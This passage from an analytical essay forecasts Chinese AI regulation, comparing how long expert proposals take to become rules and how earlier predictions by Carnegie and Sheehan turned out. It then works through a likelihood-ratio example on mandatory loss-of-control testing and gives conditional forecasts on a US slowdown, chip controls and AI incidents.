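| Protection for delivery riders | Magazine article based on sociologists' research, September 2020 | CAC draft, August 2021 | 11 months |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent Research Institute, May 2020 | CAC draft, January 2022 | 20 months |
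| AI as a threat to human survival or control | Statement signed by Zeng Yi and others, May 2023 | TC260 framework, September 2024 | 16 months |
| National AI safety institute | Conference panel, June 2024 | CnAISDA, February 2025 | 8 months, in a different form |
| National AI law | Academy of Social Sciences draft, August 2023 | None by early December 2026 | More than 39 months so far |

Scientists and sociologists had worked on several of these ideas before the dates shown in the table. Most of the ideas also succeeded at least in part, whereas a proposal picked at random would probably take longer to succeed, if it succeeded at all.

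The short delays depended on events. Officials acted on the riders' problems after a public outcry, and on the safety institute as an international meeting approached. A forecaster therefore should not expect a regulation in the fourth year just because a professor has warned of a danger for three.

Official drafts are a much better guide to timing than what advisers say. The recommendation algorithm rules took effect six months after the CAC published its draft, the deep synthesis rules after eleven and a half, and the generative AI rules after four. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) reports that the CAC published its draft on AI services that imitate people on 27 December 2025. Those rules took effect six and a half months later. For a rule to be in force by the end of 2027, its draft would have to appear by mid-January of that year at the slowest of these speeds,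 or by late August at the fastest.

*China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025) explains that a law usually needs three readings in the legislature. But amending an existing law can be quick. In September 2025, legislators first reviewed the amendment that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone forecasting a new legal duty for AI developers should therefore consider CAC rules and amendments as well as the long-awaited AI law.

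### How earlier predictions turned out

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the next month's World AI Conference in Shanghai an "early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence within China. They suggested watching how seriously top leaders engaged with the safety of the most advanced AI, and whether concrete commitments followed. Chinese companies updated a safety pledge at the conference, which could count as a concrete commitment, although it was still voluntary.

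The test was inconclusive because Singer and colleagues had not said which result would count as a pass. They also assumed that a conference could reveal an organisation's influence over the government. The updated pledge showed that CnAISDA could bring companies together, but its members already had access to officials.

The same paper predicted that CnAISDA would matter mainly by raising its members' standing. That fits Sheehan's later account, in which CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab, Yao and Xue all play significant roles, though they might have played them without CnAISDA.

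Sheehan was more clearly wrong about the timing of a national AI law. In 2023 he thought a draft might appear by 2024. The State Council had put the law in its annual plan, but the ministries had not necessarily agreed on its contents. Sheehan also saw the narrower regulations as groundwork for a national law, but they may have made it less urgent. His broader prediction, that China would probably pass such a law "in the years ahead", has no deadline and could still come true.

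Forecasters could easily repeat this mistake with the NDRC's promises of July and November 2026 to speed up the law. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. That is a weaker commitment than speeding up the law itself. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a newsletter from the firm AFD China published on Mondaq, set out priorities for the next three to five years, with a national law to follow only once the necessary conditions were in place.

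Sheehan's 2023 predictions about the regulators had mixed results. He thought the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that MOST might become more prominent. By 2026 he described nearly the opposite. The first prediction depended on the CAC remaining mainly a content regulator, but it began handling other risks with the help of TC260 and CNCERT. The second depended on the 2023 reorganisation strengthening MOST as a regulator, but it turned the ministry towards advice and long-term planning. He was right that China would continue to issue narrow rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content in 2025, but this only required the CAC to carry on as before.

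After Xi's April 2025 study session, Scott Singer predicted that regulation would follow soon, assuming that stronger language from Xi would bring stronger rules. He was half right. Within six months the legislature had added AI safety oversight to the Cybersecurity Law, but the new article set no detailed duties for companies.

The governments' own announcements can mislead too. In September 2026, the White House said the new AI dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Business Times reported that the two governments were expected to hold it around the Shenzhen summit. By early December, neither government had announced a meeting. Officials may have met privately, but anyone who assumed that the governments had agreed on an agenda and assigned staff before announcing a date seems to have been wrong.

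Predictions that depended on one agency continuing its usual work did better than those that depended on several bodies agreeing by a certain date. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid some of these problems by stating in advance what will count as a yes. Carnegie could have made its test gradable by asking, for example, whether a Chinese ministry would cite CnAISDA's work in a binding rule by the end of 2025.

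### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether, by 31 December 2027, China will require AI models to be tested for loss of control before release. The answer is yes only if a binding rule or mandatory standard in force by then makes at least some developers test, before release, whether a model can evade human control. Voluntary pledges, drafts and general demands for "controllable" AI do not count.

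The numbers in this example are illustrative. The forecaster starts with a probability of 15 percent, or odds of 15 to 85 (about 0.18). They then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each new signal. The ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the answer turns out to be yes, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer turns out to be no.

| Signal | Chance of seeing it if yes | Chance of seeing it if no | Likelihood ratio |
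|---|---|---|---|
| A professor warns about loss of control | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| *Qiushi* publishes a warning | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| A standards committee starts a relevant project | 60% | 20% | 3 |

The professor's warning adds little because professors would probably warn about loss of control whatever the government planned. The standards project adds more because a committee has to commit staff and time to it. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.4, which raises the odds from about 0.18 to 0.95, a probability of about 49 percent.

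But multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent of one another once we know whether the answer is yes or no, and they may not be. The AI incidents of summer 2026 could have led the professor to speak, *Qiushi*'s editors to accept an article and the committee to start its project. In that case, once the forecaster knows about the project, the other two signals add almost nothing. If the right ratio for all three together is only 3, the odds rise to about 0.53 and the probability to about 35 percent. The forecaster who reached 49 percent would have gained the extra 14 points by counting the same news more than once.

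Dates and named sources can help detect a shared cause. If the committee started its project before the incidents, the project is more independent evidence than if it started a week after them. Two news stories may also describe the same project. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development to operation, according to Báo Mới. These could include the mandatory standard on AI agents that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported in September, so a forecaster should not automatically count the two reports as separate evidence.

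The ratio should also depend on a project's subject. In July the journalist Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models. The risks it covered included data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. A model could pass tests for both and still resist being shut down, so a forecaster should give this benchmark a ratio much closer to 1 than a project on loss of control.

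The starting probability can matter more than any of these signals. With the same combined ratio of 3, a forecaster who starts at 5 percent reaches about 14 percent, and one who starts at 30 percent reaches about 56 percent. A forecaster might start high because the CAC already makes many AI services pass a security assessment before launch and could add a test for loss of control to it. But the CAC has run these assessments since 2023 without making such a test compulsory, which is a reason to start lower.

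A lack of news should lower the forecast. Suppose that by the end of August 2027 the CAC has published no draft and no mandatory standard is close to completion. If this silence is a fifth as likely when the answer will be yes as when it will be no, the 35 percent forecast falls to about 10 percent.

### Three conditional forecasts

A forecaster can use the same method to predict what Beijing would do if a particular event happened. The percentages below are rough judgments, not calculations.

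If independent inspectors confirmed that the leading American companies had slowed development of their most advanced models, Beijing would probably praise the decision and ask for a larger UN role. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded similarly on 15 September 2026 when journalists asked about American warnings. He called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said China wanted the UN to take the main role in governing it, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A confirmed American slowdown is unlikely soon, however, because Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as VOA reported.

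A matching Chinese slowdown is much less likely, since senior scientists such as Gao Wen opposed one and no official is known to have asked for it. A slower America would also give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. The best argument that China might slow down too comes from Li Yan, who described the two countries as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. If each fears that the other will continue in secret, verification would remove part of the reason to keep going. I still think there is only about a 15 percent chance that China would accept, within a year, a limit that foreigners could check.

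A forecaster can already test advisers' views against the response to tighter chip controls. Under the American rule of November 2026, data centres abroad need a licence to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing power from chips rented abroad, while an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from* puts the share at roughly 30 percent. Tencent said losing this access could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans.

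Chinese chipmakers could gain, however. The day after the announcement, shares in Zhipu fell 6.8 percent, while shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose as much as 9 percent. Beijing will therefore probably protest, increase support for Chinese chips and wait to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Hindustan Times that China was showing "some patience" and that its response would depend on the effect on Chinese companies. His view deserves more weight than most scholars' because he works for the ministry that would impose many of the countermeasures. A reasonable estimate of the chance that Beijing imposes a specific countermeasure within six months of the rule is 40 percent.

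Experts would matter most after a serious AI incident inside China, such as a Chinese system causing deaths or disabling a hospital network. Officials would need a quick explanation and might adopt proposals that specialists had already written, including the mandatory safety policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The CAC could also act quickly. It helped issue labelling rules within about three months of the release of the face-swapping app Zao in 2019, and published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. If officials publicly blamed AI for the incident, the chance of a new binding duty on developers within a year might be 70 percent. Beijing would be less likely to tell Washington promptly, since the incident could reveal a weakness in Chinese infrastructure.

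| If this happens | Early signs of the expected response | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Verified US slowdown | Praise and calls for a UN role; continued funding for larger Chinese models | Xi calls for a slower pace; Beijing offers inspections or delays a major training project |
| Tighter chip controls | Protests without specific measures; more money for Chinese chips; limits on Nvidia purchases continue | New curbs on mineral exports before the US enforces its rule; Beijing abandons its preference for Chinese chips |
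| Serious AI incident in China | The CAC suspends the service; the government sends investigators; TC260 speeds up a standard | No new duty after a year; officials punish only the people who spread the news |

A concealed incident would make the last forecast impossible to grade, so the question should cover only incidents that officials acknowledge. Several events will soon test the chip forecast. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December 2026, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Data centres that already serve Chinese clients have until February to obtain an American licence or drop those clients, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* explains. Xi would seem to value the truce more than this forecast assumes if Washington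 refused most licences and Beijing still did nothing, and less if Beijing retaliated before the deadline.
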